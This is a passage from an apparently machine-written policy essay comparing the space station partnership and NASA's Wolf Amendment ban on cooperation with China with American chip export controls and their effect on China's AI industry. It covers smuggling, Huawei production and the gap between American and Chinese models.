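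The threat of losing something that neither can replace alone has kept Russia and the United States together on the station. A partner that left would lose most of the station's value, because part of a station is of little use by itself. That threat would be much weaker in a joint AI project. A trained model is a set of files, so a departing country might take a full copy and, with enough chips, run it without help. It would also keep whatever its researchers had learned about training the next model.

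MacAskill's plan to encrypt the model and divide it among the founders would recreate that threat if the technology worked, but it would not control what researchers know. A partner can build a station module with little more than a description of the one next to it, whereas researchers who train a single model together can hardly avoid sharing their knowledge.

Money would also be less persuasive to China. In 1993, $400 million mattered to a Russian space program that could hardly pay its suppliers. The United States would need to offer China something much more valuable, such as the advanced chips that supporters of exclusion least want to give it.

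The United States and China already depend on each other for chips and rare earths, much as the station's American and Russian segments depend on each other for power and propulsion. But the station's partners stayed interdependent for decades, while both countries are now trying to end their reliance on each other.

Many AI agreements would also be harder to check than the deals that worked best on the station. NASA could see whether a Soyuz had docked, but not whether a Russian institute was advising Iranian engineers. A promise not to train a dangerous model in secret is more like the second case. The station's record is therefore less encouraging for a treaty to limit AI than its long survival suggests.

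Countries could divide up some kinds of AI cooperation as they did the station. For example, China and the United States could agree on a method for testing whether models help people make biological weapons. Each would test its own models on its own computers and share only the results. Each would still have to decide whether to believe the other's results. NASA took two years to satisfy itself about Russia's standards for building modules, and a leading AI company may replace its best model several times in two years.

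## What barring China from American space programmes achieved

In October 2007 a Chinese vice-minister said his country hoped to become the seventeenth partner in the International Space Station. Three years later NASA's head, Charles Bolden, spent about a week in China to find out whether Chinese astronauts could work on the station. He describes the trip in Secure World Foundation's *10 Years of the Wolf Amendment* (2021), the transcript of a public discussion. His hosts took him to their launch site in the Gobi Desert and let him inside the module that would become their first space laboratory. NASA then began to draft an agreement by taking the one that had brought Russia into the station and substituting China for Russia.

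Congressman Frank Wolf, who chaired the House subcommittee that funded NASA, had told Bolden not to go. In April 2011 Congress passed Wolf's ban. NASA kept working on the draft until the end of Barack Obama's presidency and several times thought it was almost finished, but the two countries never signed it.

### What the law forbids

The Wolf Amendment bars NASA and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from spending their funds to plan, agree to or carry out any bilateral activity with China or a Chinese-owned company. It also bars the use of those funds to host official Chinese visitors at places that NASA owns or uses. Congress has to renew the ban each year. These terms are for the 2026 financial year and come from a spending bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published.

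Congress can pass a law to allow a particular project. Otherwise, NASA or OSTP can approve an exception after consulting the FBI and certifying that the activity poses no risk of giving China technology, data or other information that matters to national or economic security. It must also certify that the activity will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. At least 30 days before the activity, the agency must send the certification to the FBI and the House and Senate appropriations committees, with the activity's purpose, agenda, main participants, place and time.

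Neither the FBI nor the committees have to agree to the certification. But an official who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak can't honestly certify that there is "no risk". The committees that receive the certification also decide NASA's next budget.

Multilateral contact stays legal because the ban covers only bilateral activity. NASA staff can meet Chinese officials at the United Nations or an international congress without certification. The rule is less clear when two members of a larger project need to talk to each other. NASA and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had agreed to coordinate their satellite data on the Himalayas through a research centre in Nepal. The law led NASA to suspend the work, and Bolden had to go through certification in 2013 to discuss resuming it, according to Physics Today's *Ban on US–China space-program ties means missed opportunities for NASA* (2013).

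The ban covers university research funded by NASA. NASA (2012) applied it to grants and cooperative agreements, and the University of Texas at El Paso's *NASA Restrictions on Funding Activity with the People's Republic of China* explains that it covers joint work even when no money is exchanged. Case Western Reserve University's *NASA Restrictions on Bilateral Activities with China* bars a professor with a NASA grant from sending the resulting data directly to a colleague at a Chinese university.

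The limits on NASA's dealings with China don't apply to most of the American government. The weather agency NOAA exchanges information on space weather with China. The American military can also talk to China about space more easily than NASA can, and it warns China when an object may come too close to the Chinese space station.

### How caution spread

In 2013 six Chinese scientists applied to attend a conference at NASA's Ames Research Center about the Kepler telescope, which looked for planets around other stars. Ames refused all six, claiming in an email that the law forbade it to host any Chinese citizen, even one who worked at an American institution. One of the six was a Yale researcher whose senior colleague, Debra Fischer, threatened to withdraw her team, according to Physics World's *Astronomers call off boycott of NASA conference*.

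In *Text of October 2013 Wolf Letter to Bolden Regarding Chinese Nationals*, Wolf (2013) replied that Ames had misread his law, which restricted Chinese individuals only if they officially represented their government. In *Text of Bolden Response to Wolf Letter Re Chinese Participation*, Bolden (2013) blamed mid-level managers who had not consulted headquarters. NASA let the scientists reapply.

The managers had some reason to be nervous. That March, federal agents had arrested a Chinese contractor from another NASA centre as he tried to leave the country, though his computer turned out to hold nothing sensitive. At Wolf's urging, NASA temporarily stopped giving new credentials to citizens of certain countries, eight in all according to Physics Today's *NASA will let banned Chinese scientists reapply for conference* (2013). The conference organisers didn't realise that NASA had since lifted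 the restriction.

The Kepler refusals came from the law, a separate security policy and a misunderstanding of both. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Wolf Shirks Responsibility for Effects of China Ban* points out that NASA's scientists avoided Chinese colleagues even before the 2011 law.

The same year, NASA cancelled a special tour of its Houston centre for young American and Chinese leaders, about a week before they were due. They could still visit as ordinary tourists. Jon Lowet, who had organised the tour, later asked for an astronaut to join a conference in China and was refused. He told the Secure World Foundation event that he didn't know whether the law or changing attitudes explained the refusal.

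Officials had also seen what might happen if they angered Congress. OSTP's director, John Holdren, met Chinese officials in 2011 despite the ban, at a cost of about $3,500. He said the administration would obey the law except where it interfered with the president's exclusive right to conduct diplomacy, according to Physics Today's *Holdren at odds with lawmaker over science policy contacts with China*. Congress's auditors concluded that OSTP had broken the law against spending money without permission, as a hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2011) records, and Congress cut the office's budget sharply. Officials therefore had little to gain from proposing a project with China, and they risked serious trouble if a congressman objected.

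NASA still managed some small projects with China. By Bolden's account, it briefed Congress and then gave China data to help choose a landing site for its first Moon rover, which arrived on the Chang'e-3 spacecraft in December 2013. In January 2019 Chang'e-4 became the first spacecraft to land on the far side of the Moon. The two space agencies exchanged information about the landing, and an American orbiter photographed the site.

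Chang'e-5 brought back 1,731 grams of lunar rock and soil in December 2020. Before NASA-funded scientists could apply to study the samples, NASA had to certify that receiving them posed no threat to national security. NASA did so in late 2023, a few months after China began accepting foreign applications, and in 2025 China approved loans to two American universities. Certification can therefore work when an exchange is simple and the material comes from China. A joint mission would need far more certification because it would involve years of meetings between engineers.

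### Did it protect technology or human rights?

Wolf wanted to limit new cooperation until China improved its human rights record and reduced its spying and cyberattacks. His 2013 letter cited 19 recent American cases of trade-secret theft, 16 of which involved Chinese citizens spying for Chinese institutions. But the law can stop only leaks that occur through contact with NASA or OSTP, and hacking doesn't require such contact.

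Contact can leak valuable knowledge. Kevin Pollpeter, an expert on China's space programme, told the Secure World Foundation event that Chinese rockets succeeded just over 70% of the time in the mid-1990s and about 95% by 2021. He attributes the improvement to both widespread reforms in China's industry and illegal technology transfers from American companies.

Those transfers came from companies, however, and separate laws already cover them. Export rules for weapons technology and for dual-use goods together apply to almost all space technology. NASA already had to follow these rules before the Wolf Amendment added a second barrier.

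Even Bolden, who calls Wolf a dear friend, says the law completely failed on human rights. China's treatment of Uyghur Muslims in Xinjiang and its restrictions on voting in Hong Kong got worse in the decade after the law passed. The law is a poor way to apply pressure because it doesn't state what China would have to do to end the ban. The Iran Nonproliferation Act at least specified which transfers Russia had to stop.

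Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council under Donald Trump, offers a different defence. He says Wolf thought it wrong to cooperate with a government that abused its people so badly, whether or not refusing would change anything. China's failure to improve does not refute that argument. A stronger objection is that the United States still trades with China on a huge scale, so it is hard to see why sharing data about glaciers should be morally off limits.

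### Did exclusion cause China's space station?

In *Did Exclusion Ignite China's Drive to Compete in Space Station Technology?*, Hung (2022) opposes the ban but rejects its critics' frequent claim that it pushed China to build its own space station. The dates of the ban and the station programme support his view.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1992 | China approves a crewed space programme with a station as its third stage |
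| October 2003 | It becomes the third country to launch a person into orbit |
| October 2007 | It expresses interest in joining the International Space Station |
| September 2010 | Its leaders approve construction of a permanent station |
| April 2011 | Congress passes the Wolf Amendment |
| September 2011 | China launches Tiangong-1, a small test laboratory |
| December 2013 | Chang'e-3 lands on the Moon |
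| September 2016 | China launches a second laboratory, Tiangong-2 |
| January 2019 | Chang'e-4 lands on the far side of the Moon |
| December 2020 | Chang'e-5 returns lunar samples |
| April 2021 | The core of the permanent station, Tiangong, reaches orbit |
| May 2021 | A Chinese rover lands on Mars |
| Late 2022 | China completes Tiangong with a third large module |
| June 2024 | Chang'e-6 returns the first samples from the far side of the Moon |
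| November 2025 | China launches an empty spacecraft to replace a damaged one at Tiangong |
| February 2026 | A booster from a new rocket, the Long March 10A, makes a controlled splashdown |

The law can't have caused China to plan a station or build Tiangong-1. The plan was almost 19 years old when Congress passed the law, and Bolden had been inside the Tiangong-1 module the year before.

However, the United States had already rebuffed China in the 2000s, before the law was passed, and this may have strengthened the case in Beijing for building the permanent station. But China first planned one in 1992, before even Russia had joined the international project. Pollpeter's research suggests that China's leaders approved the crewed programme to compete with the United States and show that their country was a major space power. Sending astronauts to someone else's station would not have satisfied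 that ambition.

Membership in the International Space Station partnership might not have stopped China from building its own station. Russia is building one after more than thirty years in the partnership. In 2013 the former American astronaut Leroy Chiao told Physics Today that China might accept an invitation to cooperate a little but continue with its own plans.

The law could still have affected when China built the station, how it designed it, what it cost or who took part.

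The schedule of China's space station doesn't suggest that resentment made China hurry. In 2013 China planned to launch the first module in 2018 and finish in about 2020. The station was two or three years late, largely because China's biggest rocket failed in 2017. Without the law, it might have been finished even later, or American help might have made it earlier, and the dates aren't enough to tell which.

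The law barring China from American space programmes may have affected the design of Chinese spacecraft. Charles Bolden's team at NASA hoped that China would adopt the international docking standard, so that its spacecraft could one day use the International Space Station. American and Chinese spacecraft still have different docking mechanisms. China had already built a mechanism for Tiangong-1 when the law passed, but a later agreement with NASA might have given it a reason to change the design.

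Nobody can tell how the law affected the cost of China's space station, because China doesn't publish what it spends on space. Partners could have paid for part of the station, as they do on the International Space Station. But GAO found that bringing Russia into that project increased NASA's costs, so China might not have saved anything.

The Wolf Amendment's clearest effect was on China's choice of partners, because it made working with NASA nearly impossible. The other members of the International Space Station were free to cooperate with China, and NASA administrator Charles Bolden encouraged them to. The Italian astronaut Samantha Cristoforetti trained in China for a possible flight to its station, Tiangong, but never flew there. The European Space Agency also discussed contributing to Tiangong in return for seats for its astronauts, then set the idea aside. Europe had no such law, so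 the American one can't be the only reason China built its station without major partners.

### When America treated satellites as weapons

The United States had tried a much broader exclusion in 1999. In the 1990s, American companies launched satellites on Chinese rockets because the launches were cheap. In February 1996 one rocket crashed just after launch, destroying an American-built satellite for Intelsat. Engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes then reviewed China's investigation of the crash, and their findings reached China without the necessary licence.

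Congress responded in 1998 by ordering the government to put commercial communications satellites on the American munitions list, which covers weapons and military technology. The change took effect in March 1999. It was aimed at China but applied to customers everywhere. If a French company wanted to buy an American satellite and insure it in London, the manufacturer might now need the State Department's permission before its engineers could explain a technical fault to the buyer or the insurer.

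American manufacturers' share of the commercial satellite market then fell, by one widely repeated estimate, from 83% before 1999 to 50% about a decade later. Their trade association has cited a steeper fall, from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. The two estimates evidently measure different things. The second also begins four years before the rule changed, so the change can't have caused all of that decline.

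Analysts disagree about how much of the decline the rule caused. The telecommunications boom ended soon after 1999, leaving too many manufacturers competing for fewer orders. European companies had also merged and become stronger, and some governments preferred to buy from their own industries. But buyers did complain about American licences, and European manufacturers took advantage of the complaints.

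Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian company, sold satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts. China could launch these without American approval, and in 2007 it launched Chinasat 6B. The company abandoned the product in 2013 after learning that American suppliers had wrongly described some components as uncontrolled. For several years, the rule had encouraged a company from allied countries to design American suppliers out of its products, although the company never fully succeeded.

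The rule hurt China's launch business because most Western satellites contained American parts, so their owners could no longer use Chinese rockets. But China kept improving its rockets for its own use. By 2010 it was launching about as often as the United States, and by the end of 2020 it had more than 400 satellites in orbit, more than any other country except the United States.

In January 2013 Congress allowed the president to move most commercial satellites back to the ordinary export list, and the government did so in November 2014. Congress kept the ban on exporting them to China or launching them there. The reform thus made trade with allies easier without giving China access. American companies now build most of the world's satellites, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked, because SpaceX builds thousands for its own Starlink internet network.

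### Should Congress repeal the ban?

In *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025), Dan Hart, a former head of the launch company Virgin Orbit, argues for repeal and Dean Cheng argues against it. They agree that no American policy could have kept China from becoming a space power, so they argue instead about whether cooperation would improve China's behaviour.

Hart thinks joint projects create personal ties and reduce the risk of accidental war. Cheng calls space cooperation a "lagging indicator", meaning that it follows better relations rather than causing them. For instance, American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in 1975, after the two governments had begun to ease tensions. Hart replies that the governments negotiated the mission in the middle of the Cold War.

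Russia's record mostly supports Cheng, since Russia joined the space station only after the Soviet Union collapsed. But the partnership has outlasted good relations, and the theory that cooperation lags behind political relations doesn't fully explain that.

Hart's best example is the rescue of astronauts. China and the United States have both signed a treaty promising to help astronauts in distress, but a Chinese crew could not give an American oxygen without the right connector and pressure. The two countries could share these details, as the space station's partners do.

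A real emergency came soon afterwards, in November 2025, when China found that debris had apparently damaged a spacecraft docked at Tiangong. The astronauts who were due to leave went home in the next crew's spacecraft, and for about a week and a half the three who stayed had only the damaged one. The Space Review's *Revisiting the Wolf Amendment after 15 years* explains that SpaceX could not easily have helped because its capsule uses a different docking mechanism, and trying to adapt it would also have required talks between the American and Chinese governments. China solved the problem itself by launching an uncrewed spacecraft.

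Cheng's strongest objection is still that China's military is involved in the country's space programme and even runs its crewed flights. He also doubts that contact would build trust, since Chinese ships and aircraft still behave dangerously even though the American and Chinese navies have agreed on rules for encounters at sea.

Marco Aliberti of the European Space Policy Institute thinks foreign partners can strengthen the civilian side of China's space programme. He told a Secure World Foundation event that China's science ministry had made a joint programme with Europe one of its flagship projects, which brought the programme more money and political attention. His example suggests that cooperation can help a civilian programme grow, but it isn't evidence that cooperation makes the military less powerful.

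The Space Review's *Tame the wolf, release the panda* argues that China mainly wants recognition as a leading space power and might accept limits on spying in return for cooperation. China seems unlikely to give up much valuable intelligence for a joint mission, particularly now that it has its own space station and no longer needs NASA's.

Hart and Cheng disagree less in practice than the titles of their papers suggest. Hart would not repeal the law immediately, because China would see this as a concession. He would first negotiate small agreements on rescue, scientific data and standards for equipment on the Moon. NASA could hold some of these talks under the current law if it certified that they posed no risk.

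Congress's rule for the Pentagon offers another model. Since 2000 it has barred the Pentagon from contacts with China's armed forces that would inappropriately expose any of 12 sensitive subjects, such as nuclear operations and surveillance. The two militaries have continued to exchange visits and practise disaster relief together within those limits. Cheng cites the rule to show that NASA's restrictions are normal, while Pollpeter sees it as a way to allow more contact safely. A similar rule for NASA could list forbidden subjects, such as rocket guidance, and leave scientists free to discuss others, such as lunar dust.

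Congress shows little interest in changing Wolf's clause. It passed the 2026 spending bill, which includes the clause, by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, though members were also voting on the budgets of several departments. Robert Sutter, a China specialist at George Washington University, thinks Republicans would probably accept more cooperation if Trump wanted it as part of a deal with Beijing.

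Nobody can count the secrets that NASA's engineers would have given away at meetings the ban prevented. Supporters can also argue that critics are looking for the wrong kind of result, since a law meant to prevent leaks succeeds when nothing happens. That argument doesn't show that the ban worked, because it could equally be used to defend a law that prevented no leaks.

Europe is a better test of the Wolf Amendment because the European Space Agency has worked with China since 1976 without a similar ban, on subjects from Earth observation to human spaceflight. Evidence that China had gained important military technology through those projects would make the case for the amendment much stronger. If investigators found only shared science, ordinary export controls would probably be enough.

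## What chip export controls have done to China's AI

The Wolf Amendment denied China meetings and joint projects with NASA. The effects of the chip controls should be easier to find, because the controls deny China goods that its AI companies were already buying in large quantities.

### How the controls work

The United States restricts exports of AI chips and the means of making them. Since 2022 companies have needed a licence to sell the most powerful chips to China, and the government refuses licences by default, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026).

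Other rules cover chipmaking machines. China can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine circuit lines on silicon. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process at about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, while TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, can fit about 224 million.

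An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that feeds data to the processor quickly. Its main makers are two South Korean companies and one American company. The US government restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024.

Many key companies are outside the United States, so the controls depend on allies. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own restrictions on chipmaking machines in 2023, but these don't match the American ones exactly. For example, making stacked chips requires machines that etch deep vertical holes for the wiring. Epoch lists the American company Lam Research as subject to controls on these machines, but not its Japanese competitor, Tokyo Electron. Under such a rule, Lam loses a sale and China can still buy the machine from Tokyo Electron. Allies also have money at stake, since the Dutch company ASML expects about 20% of its 2026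 revenue to come from China.

### Four years of changing rules

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) traces the early changes in the rules, which haven't all gone in the same direction.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts advanced AI chips |
| October 2023 | It tightens the restrictions and widens their scope |
| December 2024 | It restricts high-bandwidth memory |
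| January 2025 | The Biden administration limits chip sales to much of the world |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules |
| July 2025 | It lets H20 sales resume, but China then restricts imports |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

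CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the January 2025 rule was meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) says the rule restricted sales worldwide but exempted data-centre operators that accepted strict reporting requirements. The Trump administration dropped it that May.

The H200 decision loosened the controls much further. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip that Washington had ever approved for China. The US government was to receive 25%, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) lists other conditions: sellers had to identify the final users and prevent unauthorised remote access, and total shipments to China could not exceed half of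 equivalent shipments to American users.

Few buyers seem to have benefited for long. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) describes H200 shipments stalled by regulatory uncertainty while Beijing promoted Chinese chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by late November Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China under these licences, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from weaker chips in the three months to October.

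Congress wants to make the rules stricter and harder for a president to relax. In early December 2026 its leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass:

- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad, by their location or by checks on inventory.
- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.
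- The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking machines and then impose controls on foreign companies. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines it had already sold.

Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. That week Nvidia announced it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can report where its chips are.

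### China's share of the world's computing power

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power in the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Each of the biggest American cloud companies owned more, and the Chinese share had been falling.

China's share of AI computing power is higher when counted by location rather than by ownership. An American company's data centre in Shanghai, for example, would add to China's share only when counting by location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 10% of AI computing power has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States.

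Neither figure includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. The upper limit is nearly half of the world's total of about 20 million, which mostly shows how little anyone outside the cloud companies knows. The rule of November 2026 should reduce the true number, because it requires a licence even when a data centre that already has the chips starts renting a lot of computing power to a Chinese company, as Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

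### Smuggled chips

Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. It gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Its researchers estimated the number in two ways. On the export side, they added up the missing chips described in indictments and news reports, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers by how much each sold. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

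The estimated number of smuggled chips depends heavily on the share that investigators have found. If every allegation were true, the total would be about 375,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.2 million at 25%. Epoch thinks either rate is possible.

In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, though the gap doesn't prove it.

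Smuggling on this scale is a serious enforcement failure, but it also suggests that the controls have an effect. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and buyers would hardly pay that if they could easily get equally good chips at home.

### What Huawei can make

Epoch expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. The average Huawei chip has about 0.6 times the computing power of an Nvidia H100, while the average Nvidia chip has 3.9 times. Huawei's total would therefore be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

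Even that output depends on foreign parts. About half of Huawei's chips will use slower memory that Chinese companies can make. Another 510,000 will use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese buyers stockpiled before the December 2024 restriction or smuggled in afterwards. Only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so the restriction's full effect may not appear until 2027.

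With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei might make the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch thinks Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million in 2030, still far less than Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

*Escape Velocity*, by the technology analyst firm Futurum, is much more optimistic about China. It forecasts that China will stop depending on foreign suppliers for AI processors by 2027 or 2028, and for advanced high-bandwidth memory by 2028. Its forecasts and Epoch's are partly about different things, because China could become able to supply itself and still have far less computing power than the United States. But they disagree about memory, since Epoch expects a shortage of it to keep Huawei's output low through 2028.

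Licensed American chips could have changed China's position much faster than Huawei can. If American customers had bought a million H200s, the 50% limit would have let Chinese customers buy 500,000. An H200 has about as much raw computing power as an H100, so those chips would have provided more than half as much computing power as Huawei's output for 2026.

Huawei's software is another weakness. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and returned to Nvidia. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a more recent claim by the company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If true, the claim would be important evidence that the software problem can be solved.

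### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap between models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

CAISI estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, then looks for the earlier American model with similar ability. For DeepSeek V4 that was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the gap looked more like two months. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, but it chose its tests in advance, and some were secret, so developers couldn't prepare for those.

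An average also hides large differences between tests. DeepSeek V4 scored 96% on one mathematics competition, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a secret test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models at designing web pages and other parts of software that users see. A week later, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps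 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The results were preliminary and covered only cyberattacks, but they contradict the idea that America's lead had vanished.

AISI has also compared *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, with *closed* ones, which companies keep on their own computers. It found that recent open models match the cyber abilities of closed models from four to seven months earlier (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

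The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between China and the United States, even though many of the best open models are Chinese. If OpenAI let everyone download its best model tomorrow, the gap between open and closed models would disappear, but China would be no more capable of building such a model. If Moonshot kept its next model secret, that gap might grow even though China had made progress.

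Each gap matters for a different purpose. A hospital should worry about open models, whoever makes them, because it needs to fix its software before criminals can download a model that attacks it. A general comparing two armies should consider all of each country's models, including unreleased ones.

### Did the controls slow China or spur it?

Supporters of the controls think China would have far more computing power without them. Epoch concludes that the controls have made it "far harder, slower, and more expensive for Huawei to compete". Critics reply that the controls created a market for Chinese chips. Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia and wants to sell chips in China, said Huawei "has got China covered" if the restrictions continue, according to ARPU's *Is Huawei a Real Threat to Nvidia's AI Empire?*.

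Huawei sells many more chips than before. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. But sales would rise even if the controls forced everyone to buy worse chips, because they measure only what customers will pay for the chips they can get.

MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* finds that China began a huge project to organise its scarce computing power partly in response to the controls. But China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 dates from 2017, as King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* notes. That plan and China's big chip programmes are older than the controls, which can at most have made an existing effort larger or more urgent.

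Comparing different parts of chipmaking helps separate the two effects. The controls cover the most advanced printing machines, and Epoch expects SMIC to remain several years behind in printing until at least 2030. The controls mostly leave out the machines that bond one chip on top of another, and China is buying many of those. Besi, a leading manufacturer of them, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the last quarter. Huawei now plans to stack its processors because it can't print finer ones.

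This pattern suggests that the controls hold China back where they apply and push its engineers toward other methods. The evidence isn't conclusive, since China was already strong in assembling chips and printing them is exceptionally difficult. China is also developing its own bonding machines although it can still import them, which suggests it would want independence even without restrictions.

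The effects may also come at different times. Early figures understate the harm because Chinese companies could at first use stockpiles and chips like the H20. They also understate any boost to Chinese industry because a new factory takes years to build. Developers who have to use Huawei's chips will find faults in its software, which Huawei can fix. Epoch, which generally thinks the controls work, says this could eventually make the chips better than their specifications suggest.

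Each side's argument implies something that should be visible within a few years:

| | If the controls mainly hold China back | If they mainly strengthen its industry |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in 2027 and 2028 | Huawei's output suffers when foreign stocks run out | Chinese HBM replaces the foreign supply |
| Printing | SMIC stays several years behind | Chinese machines close much of the gap |
| Training | Developers choose Nvidia's chips whenever they can | Developers choose Chinese chips even when Nvidia's are available |

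By 2025 developers had trained only two notable Chinese models on Chinese chips, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). This supports the view that controls have held China back, at least so far. The H200 sales might have been a better test, but Beijing discouraged the purchases, so it is unclear which chips developers would have chosen freely.

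The gap between the best American and Chinese models is a poor measure of whether the export controls have worked. With distillation, a Chinese company could stay eight months behind despite having few chips. DW says that China went from as much as five years behind to only a few months behind while under American restrictions, but this doesn't show that the restrictions failed, because China might have caught up completely without them. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than a similar American model on five of seven tests. Chinese companies may have become efficient because they had few chips, but they would presumably be stronger if they had more.

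### China's own restrictions

China cut off rare earth supplies to the United States in 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes this as part of the backlash against American restrictions and cites Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said that Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to get the shipments restarted. Tariffs also contributed to the dispute, but the chip controls became something the United States could trade away, and it did so about three months after restricting the H20.

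China has since moved to restrict exports of its own AI. Reports in July 2026 said Beijing was considering limits on model exports, and on 16 October it published draft rules covering 23 AI technologies. According to The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels*, the rules would cover a model if its training took 10²⁶ calculations, it had at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or it ranked among the world's top ten on certain measures. A source expected China to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

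Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and cloud services, but giving foreigners the models themselves, or the data and expertise to reproduce them, would need approval. Anthropic recommends a similar approach for American AI.

China's Commerce Ministry says its draft export rules are meant to prevent misuse, such as attacks on infrastructure, and keep AI under human control. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, points out that the rules target industries where China's advantage is growing. The draft also covers solar power and biotechnology, so it is hard to explain only as retaliation for the chip controls.

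China's proposed AI export controls wouldn't apply to open-source technology that is already public, and some open-source exports could get automatic approval. Still, Shivam (2026) finds in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian companies and others that download Chinese models face uncertainty about future releases.

Both governments could restrict Chinese developers. If DeepSeek wanted to train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the data centre might need an American licence to rent it the chips, and DeepSeek might need a Chinese licence to put its model on foreign servers. Developers have asked Beijing whether the draft Chinese rules would allow this. If not, those rules could reduce Chinese companies' computing power more effectively than some American rules do.

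### Is the lead long enough to use?

The controls have limited China's chips more than its models. The United States hosts about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and Huawei is unlikely to close that gap this decade. CAISI estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by about eight months, which is less than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants in order to make AI safe.

The controls can't be assumed to explain the whole eight-month lead either, because American companies were ahead before 2022 and have invested much more money. Nobody has a reliable way to tell how much of the lead the controls produced. They added three months if China would have trailed by five without them, and all eight if China would have caught up.

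If AI takes over more research, the lead in chips may matter more than it has so far, because distillation doesn't supply the chips needed to run AI researchers. Chips already in American data centres will stay there, but Washington can reverse the decisions that keep China short of chips. Suppose an American company had decided in April 2025 to spend a year on safety tests, confident that the new H20 restriction would hold back its Chinese competitors. Washington let the sales resume in July, when the tests would have had nine months left. In December, with four months left, Washington announced that it would allow sales of a better chip.

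## When sharing technology can stop a race

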